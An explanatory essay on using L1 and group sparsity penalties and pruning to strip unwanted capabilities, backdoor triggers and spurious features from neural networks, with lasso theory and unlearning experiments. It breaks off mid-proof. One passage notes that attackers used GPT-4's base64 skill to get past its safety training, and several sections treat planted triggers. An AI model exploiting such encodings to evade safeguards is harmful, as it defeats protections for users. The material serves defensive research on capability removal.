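# Sparsity penalties and pruning for removing unwanted capabilities from neural networks

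## How a penalty on weights could remove a capability

A sparsity penalty is a term in a neural network's training objective that grows with the number or size of the network's non-zero weights. Statisticians first used such penalties to pick a few useful variables out of many, and engineers later adopted them to make networks smaller and cheaper to run. Some AI safety researchers are interested in using them to remove unwanted abilities. A large network trained on broad data acquires abilities that its developers did not want, and some that they never noticed. If only the weights needed for the wanted tasks improve the training objective enough to offset the penalty, the unwanted abilities might weaken or disappear during training. Pruning is a blunter method that scores weights or whole neurons and sets the chosen ones to zero directly, without a penalty.

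### Weights, loss and regularisation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. In the simplest design, each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which outputs the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss L(w), a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the wanted ones on the training data. The gradient ∂L/∂wᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes as weight i rises. A gradient step moves every weight a little way against its gradient:

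wᵢ ← wᵢ − η ∂L/∂wᵢ

Here η is the step size. Training repeats the step many thousands of times, usually on small random batches of data. A weight that makes no difference to the loss has a gradient of zero, so plain training leaves it unchanged. An ability learned from earlier data can therefore stay in the weights indefinitely, even if the current data doesn't require it.

Regularisation adds a second term to the objective, which becomes L(w) + λR(w). The function R measures the size of the weights, and the constant λ sets how heavily that size counts. Four choices of R matter here.

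The L2 penalty is half the sum of squares, ½Σwᵢ². The textbook chapter *Weight Decay* gives the resulting update as wᵢ ← (1 − ηλ)wᵢ − η ∂L/∂wᵢ, so each step first multiplies the weight by a factor slightly below one. The pull towards zero is proportional to the weight's size.

The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, Σ|wᵢ|. Its slope has the same size for every nonzero weight, so it pushes small weights toward zero as strongly as large ones. Linear regression with this penalty is called the lasso.

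The L0 penalty is the number of non-zero weights. It is the most direct measure of the aim, but gradient descent cannot minimize it directly because the count does not change when a non-zero weight changes slightly. Finding the best subset of d weights by trial means comparing 2ᵈ subsets, which is more than 10³⁰ for a hundred weights. The L1 penalty is the usual convex substitute, and *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (Bach, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) surveys the algorithms for it and its many extensions.

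A group penalty treats a block of weights as a unit. The standard version, the group lasso, sums the Euclidean norms of the blocks, Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} wᵢ²), so that all the weights in a block go to zero together. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) groups each neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights into one block, so the neuron is removed when its block reaches zero.

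### Soft-thresholding

Adding the L1 penalty to the loss and taking ordinary gradient steps does not quite produce zeros. The lecture slides of Fleuret, in *L2 and L1 penalties*, show why: a weight closer to zero than one step's pull jumps across to the other side, then back again. The remedy is a proximal update, which takes the gradient step on the loss alone and then handles the penalty exactly:

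w′ᵢ = wᵢ − η ∂L/∂wᵢ

wᵢ ← sign(w′ᵢ) · max(0, |w′ᵢ| − ηλ)

The second line is soft-thresholding. It moves every weight towards zero by the fixed amount ηλ, and a weight that would cross zero stops there. *Convex and Network Flow Optimization for Structured Sparsity* (2011) generalises this to blocks. The update multiplies the whole block by max(0, 1 − ηλ/‖w′_g‖), where ‖w′_g‖ is the block's length, so a block shorter than ηλ becomes exactly zero.

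Fleuret applied this method to a small image classifier trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. Without a penalty, the classifier misread 6.4% of the test digits. A weak penalty set 10.6% of the weights to zero and left the error at 6.8%. A stronger one set 61.9% to zero and raised the error to 10.1%. With 93.9% of the weights at zero, the classifier got about half the digits wrong. The figures are rough, since one setting between the weak and strong penalties did worse than the strong one, but they show that the method can set weights in a neural network to exactly zero and that, past some point, this reduces accuracy on the wanted task.

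### The argument from missing support

Call the data on which the network must go on performing well the retain set, and the data that represent the unwanted capability the forget set. Suppose the capability sits in a group of weights B, and no weight in B affects the network's output on any retained example. Training then continues on the retain set with an L1 penalty. The loss does not change when the weights in B change, so their gradients are zero and soft-thresholding is the only thing that moves them. After t steps each has the size

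|wⱼ(t)| = max(0, |wⱼ(0)| − tηλ)

and it reaches zero after about |wⱼ(0)|/(ηλ) steps. The conclusion does not need a convex loss. If any weight in B is non-zero, setting it to zero leaves the loss on the retain set as it was and lowers the penalty, so no minimum of the total objective has a non-zero weight in B.

With a step size of 0.001 and a penalty constant of 0.01, an unsupported weight of 0.1 loses 0.00001 at every step under L1 and reaches exactly zero after 10,000 steps. Under the L2 penalty (0.01/2)w², each step multiplies the weight by 0.99999, so after 10,000 steps it is still about 0.09. It takes roughly 69,000 steps to halve and 460,000 to fall to 0.001. Both penalties have their minimum at zero for such a weight, but only L1 reaches it in a finite number of steps. The capability is only slightly weaker, and otherwise intact, until the L2 penalty has run for a very long time.

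The L1 and L2 penalties also differ on weights that the retained data support only slightly. Fleuret notes that, for a convex loss, the L1 solution sets to zero any weight whose loss gradient at the optimum is smaller in size than λ. In his example, the loss (x − 1)² + (x − 1)³/6 has its minimum at x = 1 and a slope of −3/2 at zero. Once λ exceeds 3/2, the minimum of loss plus penalty is at exactly zero. The L2 penalty has no such cut-off. *Weight Decay* shows that in linear regression it keeps a fraction μ/(μ + λ) of the unpenalised solution along any direction in which the inputs vary by μ, which is positive whenever μ is. An L1 penalty can therefore remove an unwanted capability that is used only slightly on the retained data, but it can also remove a wanted one that is used too rarely there.

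The argument depends on three assumptions:

- The capability has weights of its own.
- The retained data do not use those weights.
- The optimiser reaches exact zeros.

The first two can hold for a single ReLU neuron whose output is positive only when a certain odd phrase appears in the input. On retained data without the phrase, the neuron outputs zero, so the loss on that data gives no gradient to its incoming or outgoing weights. A group penalty suits this case because it scales the incoming weights and the bias by a common factor. As long as the neuron's inputs stay the same, their weighted sum plus the bias keeps its sign, so the neuron still outputs zero on the retained data as its weights shrink. Elementwise L1 can change the balance between positive and negative weights and activate the neuron partway through. However, the group penalty takes longer to remove the neuron. A hundred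 weights of 0.1 form a vector of length 1, which takes 100,000 steps to shrink to zero at the settings above.

Getting weights to exactly zero depends partly on using the proximal update instead of the plain one. Random batches complicate this for weights whose gradient is zero only on average, because their gradients still vary from batch to batch.

### Does a capability have weights of its own?

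This is the most doubtful of the three assumptions. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) finds the same weakness in a range of methods for editing language models. These methods all attribute a capability to a few editable components, but the tools for making that attribution are neither robust nor scalable.

Michaud and colleagues tested the assumption on a task small enough to inspect. The input is a string of bits, some of which are control bits. Each control bit that is on selects three of the remaining bits, and the network must report whether the total number of ones among all the selected bits is odd or even. The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers on two separate families of these problems, then tried to preserve the ability to solve the hardest problem in one family while removing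 the ability to solve the hardest problem in the other.

Pruning alone was a poor way to remove only the unwanted skill. They removed neurons starting with those that mattered least to the wanted problem, and pruned as far as they could while brief retraining still restored performance on it. They could often restore some performance on the unwanted problem too. The two skills shared neurons, and how much they shared varied with the random starting point of training. They next trained the full network for 10,000 steps on the wanted problem alone, with a group penalty of strength 0.001, and then pruned it. The wanted skill survived heavier pruning than before, and they could not recover the unwanted one at any level of sparsity.

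This directly demonstrates the argument, with a more favourable result than the argument alone would predict. The skills began entangled, and training under the penalty both deleted idle weights and moved the wanted skill into fewer neurons, leaving the other neurons with nothing to counter the penalty. But the two families of problems were designed to use separate input bits, and language models' training data isn't built that way.

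The same authors had less encouraging results when they pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to specialise it in predicting Python code. After a moderate amount of retraining, removing components at random worked about as well as removing those with the lowest importance scores for Python. Random removal should have done worse if some neurons were specific to Python and the score could find them. The authors did not measure what else the pruned models could still do, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether any other skill disappeared.

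Even if a capability is clearly located in particular weights, the model may need those weights to perform well on the retained data. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on a forum post about forgetting, points out that the skill of deceiving people overlaps with the skill of noticing deceit, and that vaccine makers and weapon makers both use the microbiology needed to culture a pathogen. If the retained data included material about vaccines, the penalty would leave the weights for that microbiology in place because the model would still need them.

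### Four different targets

The literature uses "forgetting" and "unlearning" for several aims, and the argument from missing support does not fit them equally well.

A capability is an ability to do something over a wide range of inputs, such as writing working attack code. In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) want capability control to be a goal separate from alignment. Their standard is that nobody should be able to draw the capability out, in ordinary use or by deliberate attack. A model that fails a list of test questions has met a much weaker standard. They also distinguish removal from suppression, where the ability is still in the weights but does not show. Setting a weight to exactly zero looks like removal, at least for that weight, but other weights in the network may also store the ability.

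A triggered behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular cue. If someone planted it deliberately, it is called a backdoor or trojan. Retained data that lack the cue never activate the part of the network that detects it, so triggered behaviours come closest to meeting the assumptions. The response may use weights that ordinary tasks need, but removing the detector is enough to stop the cue from triggering the behaviour.

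A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. For example, a classifier might recognise cows by the grass behind them. The argument fails at its first step here because the training data reward the feature, so the loss gradient holds its weights in place as firmly as any others. A penalty can help only if the data change so that grass stops predicting cows, or if the feature adds so little beyond the real ones that the gradient supporting its weights drops below λ.

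Interest in removing the influence of particular training examples comes mainly from privacy concerns. For image models, *PruneForget* (2026) takes as its reference point the network that would result from training from scratch without those examples. The NeurIPS 2023 unlearning challenge posed the problem in this form, asking participants to make a model that estimates age from photographs of faces forget some of the photographs. The model should still be able to estimate ages afterward. aog, a commenter on the same forum post, argues that this matters for safety because a model might learn to carry out cyberattacks from many individually harmless textbooks, and erasing the influence of any one of them would not remove that ability. "Unlearning" can mean either that a model behaves as if it had never seen the examples to be forgotten or that it can no longer perform a task, and evidence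 for one does not establish the other.

### During training, afterwards, or by pruning

A developer can apply the penalty from the beginning of training, but broad training data usually contain material that rewards the unwanted capability, so training tends to preserve its weights despite the penalty. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that filtering this material out first solves the problem only if the filter catches nearly all of it. Training on very narrow data can also prevent the network from learning the wanted skill at all. In another experiment with the bit-string task, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on a compound problem that combined four simple ones. When the training data included the simple problems, 27 of 40 networks learned the compound one, but none of 40 learned it without them within two billion examples. They call the task contrived and add that many real skills,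 such as driving, do not need broad training. *Gradient routing*, a 2024 method, steers what the network learns from the unwanted data into one region of the network and deletes that region after training. This approach assumes that the capability has weights of its own. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the method outperforms filtering in simple settings where some data are mislabeled, though how much it reduces general ability is still unknown.

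The argument applies most naturally to fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of data, because the developer can choose data that don't reinforce the unwanted capability. Fine-tuning without a penalty is not enough. *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023), the post by researcher Stephen Casper on which Dearnaley and aog commented, collects evidence that large language models retain abilities that fine-tuning does not reinforce. We would expect this from the update rule when weights have no gradient. Casper mentions ordinary weight decay as a simple unlearning technique, though the worked example above suggests how slow it can be.

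Direct pruning removes parts of the network without gradually shrinking their weights first. Michaud and colleagues score each neuron by how much the loss on the retained data changes when they switch it off, then remove the neurons with the lowest scores. One can also score neurons on the forget set and remove those with the highest scores. In practice, people combine sparsity penalties with pruning. *PruneForget* describes the usual method for removing whole structures from a network as training with a sparsity penalty, pruning the groups with the smallest weights, and then fine-tuning to recover lost performance.

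### Capabilities nobody has listed

Scoring neurons on a forget set requires somebody to have thought of the danger, while a penalty on weights requires only a description of what to keep. Casper calls this second approach passive scoping, or whitelisting, in contrast to active scoping, which works from a blacklist of undesirable abilities. It appeals to him because the hardest failures to guard against are those that developers can neither provoke nor foresee before release, such as hidden triggers or unexpected kinds of misuse, and a model without any abilities outside its intended purpose would not have those failures either.

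Anwar and colleagues give an example of a capability that nobody thought to list. GPT-4 could read and answer text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and attackers used this to get past its safety training. They pose as an open question whether compression or distillation (training a new, usually smaller network to reproduce an old one's outputs) can remove unknown undesirable capabilities, and what kinds of capability a model loses when developers compress it. Their evidence that it might is thin, because it is a single comparison between two commercial models whose training may have differed in other ways. GPT-4 turbo, which they describe as a compressed and distilled GPT-4, was considerably worse than GPT-4 at handling text in cipher.

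Later work has clarified the question but only partly answered it. Michaud and colleagues describe the aim as building systems that are strong but narrow, partly because such systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that a model trained to match the behaviour of one without a capability can still have that capability in latent form, where an attacker can reach it. It also reports that distilling the model into a new network removes the capability while keeping the wanted behaviour. This supports the idea that a new network tends not to acquire capabilities it isn't trained to copy. However, the experimenters chose the capabilities in advance and trained a new network, whereas a penalty has to remove capabilities from the existing one.

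Whitelisting also becomes harder as the model is expected to do more. The model could lose any ability the retained data leave out, such as using rare languages, handling unusual but legitimate requests, or refusing dangerous ones. A retain set can cover nearly everything a developer wants from a model that only reads digits, but for a general assistant it would have to cover almost all useful work. Data that broad may well help preserve some abilities the developer wanted to remove. For example, Base64 appears in ordinary computer code, so retaining code could also preserve the ability to read Base64.

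## Which weights vanish in a linear model

The argument from missing support covers only weights that have no effect on the retained data. Many unwanted weights belong to features that are correlated with features the wanted task needs, so both the loss gradient and the penalty act on them. Researchers understand this case best in linear regression, where the loss is convex, each weight belongs to one input feature, and theorems state when the lasso sets the right weights to exactly zero.

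### The lasso and its optimality conditions

Suppose each of n training examples has p features x₁, …, x_p and a numerical label y, and that

y = w*₁x₁ + w*₂x₂ + … + w*_p x_p + noise

Most of the true weights w* are zero. A feature is relevant if its true weight is not zero and irrelevant otherwise. All the features have mean zero and variance 1. The lasso picks the weights w that minimise

(1/2n) Σ (y − Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

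where the first sum runs over the examples. The question is whether the support of the solution matches the support of w*.

The residual of an example is its label minus the model's prediction. Let cⱼ be the average, over the examples, of feature j times the residual. This is the negative of the loss gradient for weight j, so it measures how much the loss would fall if the weight rose a little. A set of weights solves the lasso problem exactly when every feature meets one of two conditions:

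- cⱼ = λ · sign(wⱼ), if wⱼ is not zero;
- |cⱼ| ≤ λ, if wⱼ is zero.

*High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006) proves as a lemma that a weight can stay at zero as long as its feature's correlation with the residual is no larger than the penalty constant λ. But every feature that the lasso keeps has a correlation of size λ with the residual, because the penalty keeps its weight smaller than the value that would fit the data best. The residual therefore contains some signal from the relevant features, and an irrelevant feature that is correlated with them can get a nonzero weight by fitting that signal.

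If no two features are correlated, the leftover signal does no harm. *Constraints and Conditions* (Gauraha and Parui, 2016) shows that the lasso then soft-thresholds each true weight separately when there is no noise. A true weight of 1 becomes 1 − λ, and one of 0 stays at 0.

### The irrepresentable condition

The general case takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose there is no noise and the lasso solution has the right support S, with the right signs. Let C be the matrix of correlations between features, and let s be the list of signs (+1 or −1) of the true weights in S. The condition on non-zero weights then determines the solution:

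w_S = w*_S − λ C_SS⁻¹ s

Here C_SS contains the correlations among the relevant features. With these weights, an irrelevant feature j has the following correlation with the residual:

cⱼ = λ · C_jS C_SS⁻¹ s

Its weight can be zero only if this is at most λ in size. The λ cancels, which leaves

|C_jS C_SS⁻¹ s| ≤ 1 for every irrelevant feature j

The entries of C_jS C_SS⁻¹ are the coefficients from regressing feature j on the relevant features. The inequality limits the sum of these coefficients after each is multiplied by the sign of the matching true weight. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, call this the irrepresentable condition, usually stated with "less than" instead of "at most". Meinshausen and Bühlmann independently found the same condition and called it neighbourhood stability.

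We can read the condition as comparing the penalty on feature j's weight with the penalty on the weight it would replace. The coefficients give the amounts of weight on the relevant features that one unit of weight on feature j can roughly replace. If the signs match and the amounts add up to more than 1, then moving a small enough amount of weight onto feature j lowers the penalty by more than it raises the loss.

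The solution above must also keep the signs it started with, so each true weight must be larger in size than the amount by which the penalty shrinks it. This is the minimum-signal condition. When the relevant features are uncorrelated with each other, that amount is λ. *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* (Wainwright, 2006) shows that, without noise, the two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for a solution with the right signs. The irrepresentable condition prevents the lasso from keeping irrelevant features, and the minimum-signal condition prevents it from dropping relevant ones. Reducing λ can help the lasso keep relevant features, but it can't fix a violation of the irrepresentable condition, which doesn't depend on λ.

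### An example with three features

In one example, two relevant features are uncorrelated and have true weights of 1, while a third feature has a true weight of 0 and a correlation r with each of them. Regressing the third feature on the other two gives a coefficient of r for each, so the irrepresentable condition is 2r < 1. Javanmard and Montanari analyse the same design with any number of relevant features in *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition* (2013).

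Suppose r = 0.4 and the penalty is 0.1, with unlimited data and no noise. The candidate solution is (0.9, 0.9, 0). The residual is 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, and its correlation with the third feature is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. This is below the penalty of 0.1, so the third weight stays at zero and the candidate is correct.

With r = 0.6, the same candidate gives the third feature a correlation of 0.12 with the residual. This is above 0.1, so the objective falls if the third weight rises from zero. All three weights are then non-zero, and the optimality conditions become three linear equations whose solution is

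w₁ = w₂ = 1 − λ(1 − r)/(1 − 2r²)

w₃ = λ(2r − 1)/(1 − 2r²)

At λ = 0.1, this is about (0.857, 0.857, 0.071). The weights add up to 1.786, compared with 1.8 for the candidate. The penalty falls slightly more than the loss rises, so the total objective is 0.1893 instead of 0.1900.

The third weight is proportional to λ, so it shrinks as the penalty shrinks but does not reach zero until the penalty does. A heavier penalty makes things worse:

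| Correlation r | Penalty λ | Each relevant weight | Irrelevant weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.986 | 0.007 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.857 | 0.071 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.357 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.200 |

With r = 0.6 and a penalty λ between 0.7 and 1.2, the lasso keeps only the irrelevant feature. Above 1.2, it keeps no features. No value of λ keeps exactly the relevant features, so a developer who raised λ to remove the unwanted weight would lose the wanted features first.

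Whether the third weight vanishes depends on the signs of the true weights as well as the correlations. If the true weights were 1 and −1, the two coefficients would cancel, and the third weight would be zero even with r = 0.6. A developer who doesn't know the true weights can't check the condition directly, so Gauraha and Parui also state a stricter version that must hold for every combination of signs.

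### Noise, sample size and necessity

With noisy labels, the correlation of an irrelevant feature with the residual has a random part as well. Among p features, the largest random part is of the order σ√(ln p / n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The penalty has to be large enough to cover it. Let g be the gap between 1 and the left side of the irrepresentable condition. The leftover signal uses up (1 − g)λ of the allowance λ, so only gλ remains for the noise. In Javanmard and Montanari's theorem, the penalty is accordingly

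λ = (σ/g) √(2c ln p / n)

for some constant c above 1. When the irrepresentable condition holds with gap g, the relevant features are not close to being combinations of one another, and the true weights are large enough, the lasso finds the right support with probability at least 1 − 4p^(1−c).

For 1,000 features, 10,000 examples, σ = 1 and c = 2, that probability is 99.6%. The penalty is about 0.05 if the irrelevant features are uncorrelated with the relevant ones, and rises to about 0.26 if g = 0.2, as in the example with r = 0.4. Relevant features need true weights somewhat above the penalty, so a correlation that the theorem allows can still make the lasso drop wanted features with smaller weights.

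The number of irrelevant features matters less. For independent, normally distributed features, Wainwright shows that in large problems the lasso goes from almost certain failure to almost certain success at about 2k ln(p − k) + k + 1 examples, where p is the total number of features and k is the number of relevant ones. With 10 relevant features among 1,000, that is about 150 examples. Because p appears only inside the logarithm, adding many irrelevant features requires few extra examples, as long as they are independent of the relevant ones.

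The irrepresentable condition is also nearly necessary. Meinshausen and Yu (2009), in *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data*, credit three groups with proving this: Zhao and Yu, Hui Zou, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann. If the condition fails, the probability of finding the right signs does not approach 1 as the data grow, however the penalty is adjusted. The exception is the borderline case where the left side equals 1, or approaches it as the problem grows.

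### How often the condition holds

In the three-feature design, the limit on r is 1/2 because there are two relevant features. With k relevant features, it is 1/k. If a hundred features are relevant, all with positive weights, an irrelevant feature breaks the condition when its correlation with each of them is just above 0.01. Correlations that small are easy to find in real data.

Chance correlations add to the problem when there are more features than examples. Fan and Lv (2009), in *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, simulated 50 examples with 1,000 and then 10,000 independent features. A few features together could still approximate any other feature well in the sample. A selection method may then replace a relevant feature with irrelevant ones.

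Javanmard and Montanari tested the lasso on violent crime data from 1,994 American communities, with 106 features after cleaning. They fitted an unpenalised regression to all the communities and treated the 13 features with weights above 0.04 in absolute value as relevant. They then fitted the lasso to a random sample of 85 communities. With a penalty of 0.08, it kept 4 of the 13 relevant features and 4 irrelevant ones. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept 10 relevant and 8 irrelevant features. Neither penalty came close to separating the two groups, although the 0.04 cut-off is a judgement, since none of the weights in the full regression was likely to be exactly zero.

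The usual way to choose a penalty makes false inclusions more likely. Developers often use cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data, measures its error on the rest, and picks the λ with the lowest error. Meinshausen and Bühlmann studied a case where only one pair of variables is correlated, which easily satisfies the irrepresentable condition. They proved that, as the number of variables grows with the data, the penalty that gives the best predictions almost always gives the wrong support, often with many noise variables. A light penalty predicts better because it shrinks the relevant weights less, and the small irrelevant weights it leaves in the model reduce accuracy only slightly.

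The same paper also derives a heavier penalty that limits false inclusions. In a simulation, it uses the lasso to recover a network of 1,000 variables and 1,747 links from 600 observations. The lasso found 1,109 of the links and added only two false ones. It missed more than a third of the true links, which would be a serious loss if each were an ability the developer wanted to keep.

### Irrelevant features and unwanted features

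Even a perfect result from the lasso would remove only features that are irrelevant in the training distribution, which are not necessarily the features people want removed. Meinshausen and Bühlmann define the true weights as those that give the best linear prediction of one variable from all the others. Under this definition, a feature has a true weight of zero when it adds nothing to the prediction given the other features, regardless of whether it causes the label or whether anyone would approve of its use.

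In a simple example, a linear model scores how much the animal in a photograph resembles a cow. The correct score, z, has variance 1. The model uses two features. The first is a measurement of the animal's shape, which equals z plus an independent error of variance 0.25. The second is the amount of grass in the background, which has variance 1, a correlation of 0.6 with z, and no correlation with the error in the shape measurement. Grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow, but it improves the prediction because the shape measurement is imperfect. The best linear predictor has weights of about 0.72 on shape and 0.17 on grass. Its mean squared error is 0.18, compared with 0.20 for the best predictor that uses shape alone.

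The true weight of grass is therefore 0.17. With a penalty of 0.1, the lasso gives shape a weight of 0.67 and grass a weight of 0.10. Both weights are nonzero, which is the correct support for the problem the developer set. The harm appears on other photographs. The unpenalised predictor's error rises to 0.24 if grass is unrelated to cows there, and to 0.29 if the correlation is −0.6. The predictor based on shape alone has an error of 0.20 in all three settings.

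For a correlation ρ between grass and z and a measurement error of variance v, the true weight of the grass is

vρ / (1 + v − ρ²)

This is zero only if v or ρ is zero. The developer can therefore make the grass irrelevant by changing the data, either by measuring the shape perfectly or by collecting photographs in which grass and cows are unrelated.

The penalty does let the developer remove the weight on grass without changing every training photograph. If the developer gives some of the photographs random backgrounds, the correlation between grass and z falls in proportion to their share. Without a penalty, grass keeps some weight until every background is random. With a penalty of 0.1, its weight reaches exactly zero once the correlation falls to 0.36, which takes random backgrounds in about 41% of the photographs. With a penalty of 0.01, reaching zero takes random backgrounds in about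 92%.

The developer could also raise the penalty without changing the data. In this example, a penalty of about 0.23 reduces the weight on grass to zero and leaves a weight of 0.62 on shape. This works because grass is a much weaker predictor than shape. A penalty on the size of weights cannot selectively remove a spurious feature that predicts the training labels as well as the wanted features do.

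The problem is even harder when the spurious feature matches the wanted one perfectly in the training data. Meinshausen and Yu note that if two equally sparse sets of weights give identical predictions on all the training examples, no method can tell from those examples which set is the true one. The L1 penalty can still favour one set arbitrarily. Gauraha and Parui illustrate this with a single training example whose two features have values 2 and 1. The label is b times the second feature, but the weights that fit it with the smallest L1 penalty are b/2 on the first feature and zero on the second. The penalty selects the wrong feature because its value is larger, so a smaller weight is enough. If the values were swapped, it would select the right one. Rescaling all features to the same variance, as Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend, removes this bias, but two identical features would then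 tie.

The opposite extreme is a planted trigger that never appears in the retained data. Its feature is always zero there, so it has no correlation with any residual and satisfies the second optimality condition at every penalty. This is the linear version of the argument from missing support.

### Better selection and weaker guarantees

Several methods find the right support when the ordinary lasso can't. Zou's adaptive lasso (2006) first fits the model to estimate each weight, then runs the lasso with a separate penalty for each feature, larger when the first estimate was smaller. In the three-feature example with r = 0.6, the first pass could be the lasso solution (0.857, 0.857, 0.071). Dividing the penalty of 0.1 by these estimates gives about 0.117 for each relevant feature and 1.4 for the irrelevant one. The second pass then returns (0.883, 0.883, 0). The irrelevant feature's weight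 is zero because its correlation with the residual is 0.14, far below its penalty of 1.4. Javanmard and Montanari note that the adaptive lasso's guarantee holds only for a fixed number of features as the amount of data grows, so it doesn't cover a model with more weights than examples.

Their own remedy, the Gauss-Lasso, also has two stages. It runs the lasso, then refits the selected features by ordinary least squares and keeps the k largest weights. With r = 0.6, the refit returns weights close to (1, 1, 0), and the last step removes the irrelevant feature. The guarantee holds for correlations up to nearly 1/√k, compared with 1/k for the lasso alone. That is about 0.71 instead of 0.5 for two relevant features, and 0.1 instead of 0.01 for a hundred. The user has to know k or infer it from a gap in the refitted weights. In the crime data, penalties of 0.02 or less produced such a gap, with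 mostly relevant features above it and mostly irrelevant ones below.

These methods do not help remove the grass feature. Its true weight is 0.17, so a method that is better at finding the true support will keep it more reliably.

Meinshausen and Yu proved that even when the irrepresentable condition fails, the ordinary lasso's weights still approach the true weights as the data grow, as long as the number of relevant features is small compared with the number of examples and no small group of features is too close to being linearly dependent. The lasso then keeps, with high probability, every relevant feature whose true weight is large enough, and gives very small weights to any irrelevant features it keeps. In the example with r = 0.6, lowering the penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the irrelevant weight from 0.071 to 0.007.

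Leaving small false weights in the model is usually good enough for prediction, but whether it is good enough for removal depends on the aim. A weight of 0.007 has almost no effect on typical inputs, but an unusually large input could make it matter. Because the false weights are small and the relevant ones are not, a cut-off between the two sizes can remove the false ones. This is one justification for the common practice of training with a penalty and then pruning the smallest weights.

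### Deleting training examples from a convex model

L1-penalised convex models come with a formal guarantee for one kind of unlearning. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (Suriyakumar and Wilson, 2022) studies how to delete a person's data from a trained model on request, without retraining it. The result must be statistically close to that of retraining without the deleted examples. For any set of possible models, the probability that the deletion procedure returns a model in that set must be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus δ. The same must hold with the two procedures swapped. When ε and δ are small, someone who sees the final model can learn very little about whether the deleted examples were ever used.

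The procedure has three steps for each deleted example:

1. Estimate how far the best weights move without the example. The estimate is the gradient of the example's loss, multiplied by the inverse of the loss's matrix of second derivatives and divided by n.
2. Apply a proximal step for the penalty, adapted to the same matrix. For L1 this can set weights to exactly zero.
3. Add random normal noise to every weight, to hide the remaining difference from a retrained model.

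The method computes and inverts the matrix only once, so later deletions take little computation. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, and limits on how fast the loss and its second derivatives change. The penalty need only be convex. Under these conditions, deleting m of n examples moves the best weights by at most order m/n, and the procedure's estimate, before noise is added, is within order m²/n² of the retrained weights. Ignoring constants, deleting 10 of 10,000 examples gives bounds of 1/1,000 and 1/1,000,000.

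Suriyakumar and Wilson tested the L1 version on a medical dataset, with a logistic regression that predicts whether a patient needs more than 30 mg of the blood thinner warfarin per week. Their procedure was about 30 times faster than retraining, with a small loss of accuracy. The noise in the third step reaches every weight, so the weights that the proximal step set to zero are no longer zero in the returned model.

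Suriyakumar and Wilson prove that the guarantee can also fail when the developer chose λ by cross-validation on data that included the deleted examples. In their counterexample, the model estimates an average, and cross-validation chooses between no penalty and an infinite one. One data point equals n and the rest equal −1/n. With the outlier n included, cross-validation picks the infinite penalty, so the estimate is zero. Retraining without the outlier would pick no penalty and give −1/n, but the deletion procedure keeps the old penalty, so its estimate stays at zero. This difference of 1/n is much larger than the noise, which is of order 1/n², so someone could still tell from the model that the outlier was once in the data.

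Even when the guarantee holds, deletion does not remove a capability that many examples support, as with the textbooks in aog's comment. Deleting ten photographs of cows on grass from a set of ten thousand would fully meet the deletion standard but barely change the weight on grass. To make grass irrelevant by deletion alone, the developer would have to delete enough photographs to break its correlation with cows. In the example above, that is a large share of the data, which makes the m²/n² bound too loose to be useful. Setting the weight on grass to zero would stop the model from using grass but would not meet the deletion standard for any photograph, because the weight on shape would still depend on all of them.

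## When proximal updates reach exact zeros

The lasso's optimality conditions describe the exact minimum of the objective, which training only approaches. A weight that is zero at the minimum could shrink to 0.001, then 0.0001, without ever reaching zero. An algorithm has support identification if, after finitely many steps, its weights have the same pattern of zeros as the solution and keep it. This does not guarantee that those zeros are the ones the developer wanted. Bertsekas proved a version of this property decades ago for problems whose variables cannot be negative, and later researchers extended it to penalties such as L1.

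### Why the zeros appear

Suppose the loss has curvature between μ > 0 and M in every direction. The algorithm repeats the proximal update with the full gradient and a step size of η = 1/M. Let ŵ be the solution, as distinct from the true weights w*.

A proximal update leaves the solution ŵ unchanged. If ŵᵢ is not zero, the gradient step moves it away from zero by ηλ and soft-thresholding moves it back by the same amount. If ŵᵢ is zero, the gradient step moves it by at most ηλ and soft-thresholding returns it to zero.

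From anywhere else, an update brings the weights closer to the solution. For a quadratic loss, the gradient step multiplies the error along each principal direction by 1 minus η times the curvature in that direction, a factor between 0 and 1 − μ/M. Soft-thresholding cannot increase the distance between two sets of weights. The distance D_k from the solution after k steps therefore satisfies

D_k ≤ (1 − μ/M)ᵏ D₀

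and the same bound holds for other losses with these curvature limits.

A shrinking distance is not enough to produce exact zeros. The zero weights also need some slack in their optimality condition. The margin is the smallest slack that any of them has:

δ = λ − max |∂L/∂wᵢ(ŵ)|, over all i with ŵᵢ = 0

In the noiseless linear model, the margin is gλ, where g is the gap in the irrepresentable condition. Nutini, Schmidt and Hare (2017) give a short proof in *"Active-set complexity" of proximal gradient* that a positive margin is sufficient. The proof starts with a weight that is zero at the solution, when the current weights are at distance D from the solution.

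1. The weight is at most D in size.
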